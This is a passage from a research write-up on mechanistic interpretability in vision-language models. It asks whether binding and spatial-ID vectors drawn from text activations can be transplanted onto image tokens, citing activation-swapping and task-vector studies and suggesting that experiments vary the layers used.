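| Fail | Fail | The image uses some other code, or the experiment used the wrong layers |

If both worked, one could remove the location directions from the text vectors and try again. An overlap is plausible, because Cui and colleagues found that the language model forms its own order code for objects in a row. Kang and colleagues found that the activations for the word "left" lie closer to the spatial IDs for the left of an image. But they measured those IDs at words, and the IDs have to help the model say "left", so the similarity may have little to do with binding.

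The result could depend on the choice of layers. When Kang and colleagues swapped activations between an image and its mirror image, swapping the patches mattered mostly in early layers, while swapping the words for objects mattered only in a narrow middle range. A text vector from a middle layer might therefore fail at the patches because the model has already extracted their information by then. Experiments should vary the source and destination layers separately.

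Related experiments suggest that vectors can be moved from text to images. Luo and colleagues took task vectors from written examples and inserted them into questions about images, with no other indication of the task. Idefics2's accuracy was 0.51 with the inserted vectors, compared with 0.18 when the written examples were in the prompt instead. But they inserted the vectors at a text token after the image, and a task vector specifies what to look up rather than which things belong together.

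*Through the LENS* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it changes the image tokens. In LLaVA, pushing them towards a group of mostly text activations had about as much effect as pushing them towards a group of mostly image activations. This suggests that image tokens can use directions from text for content, but the groups represent concepts, so the result doesn't test binding vectors.
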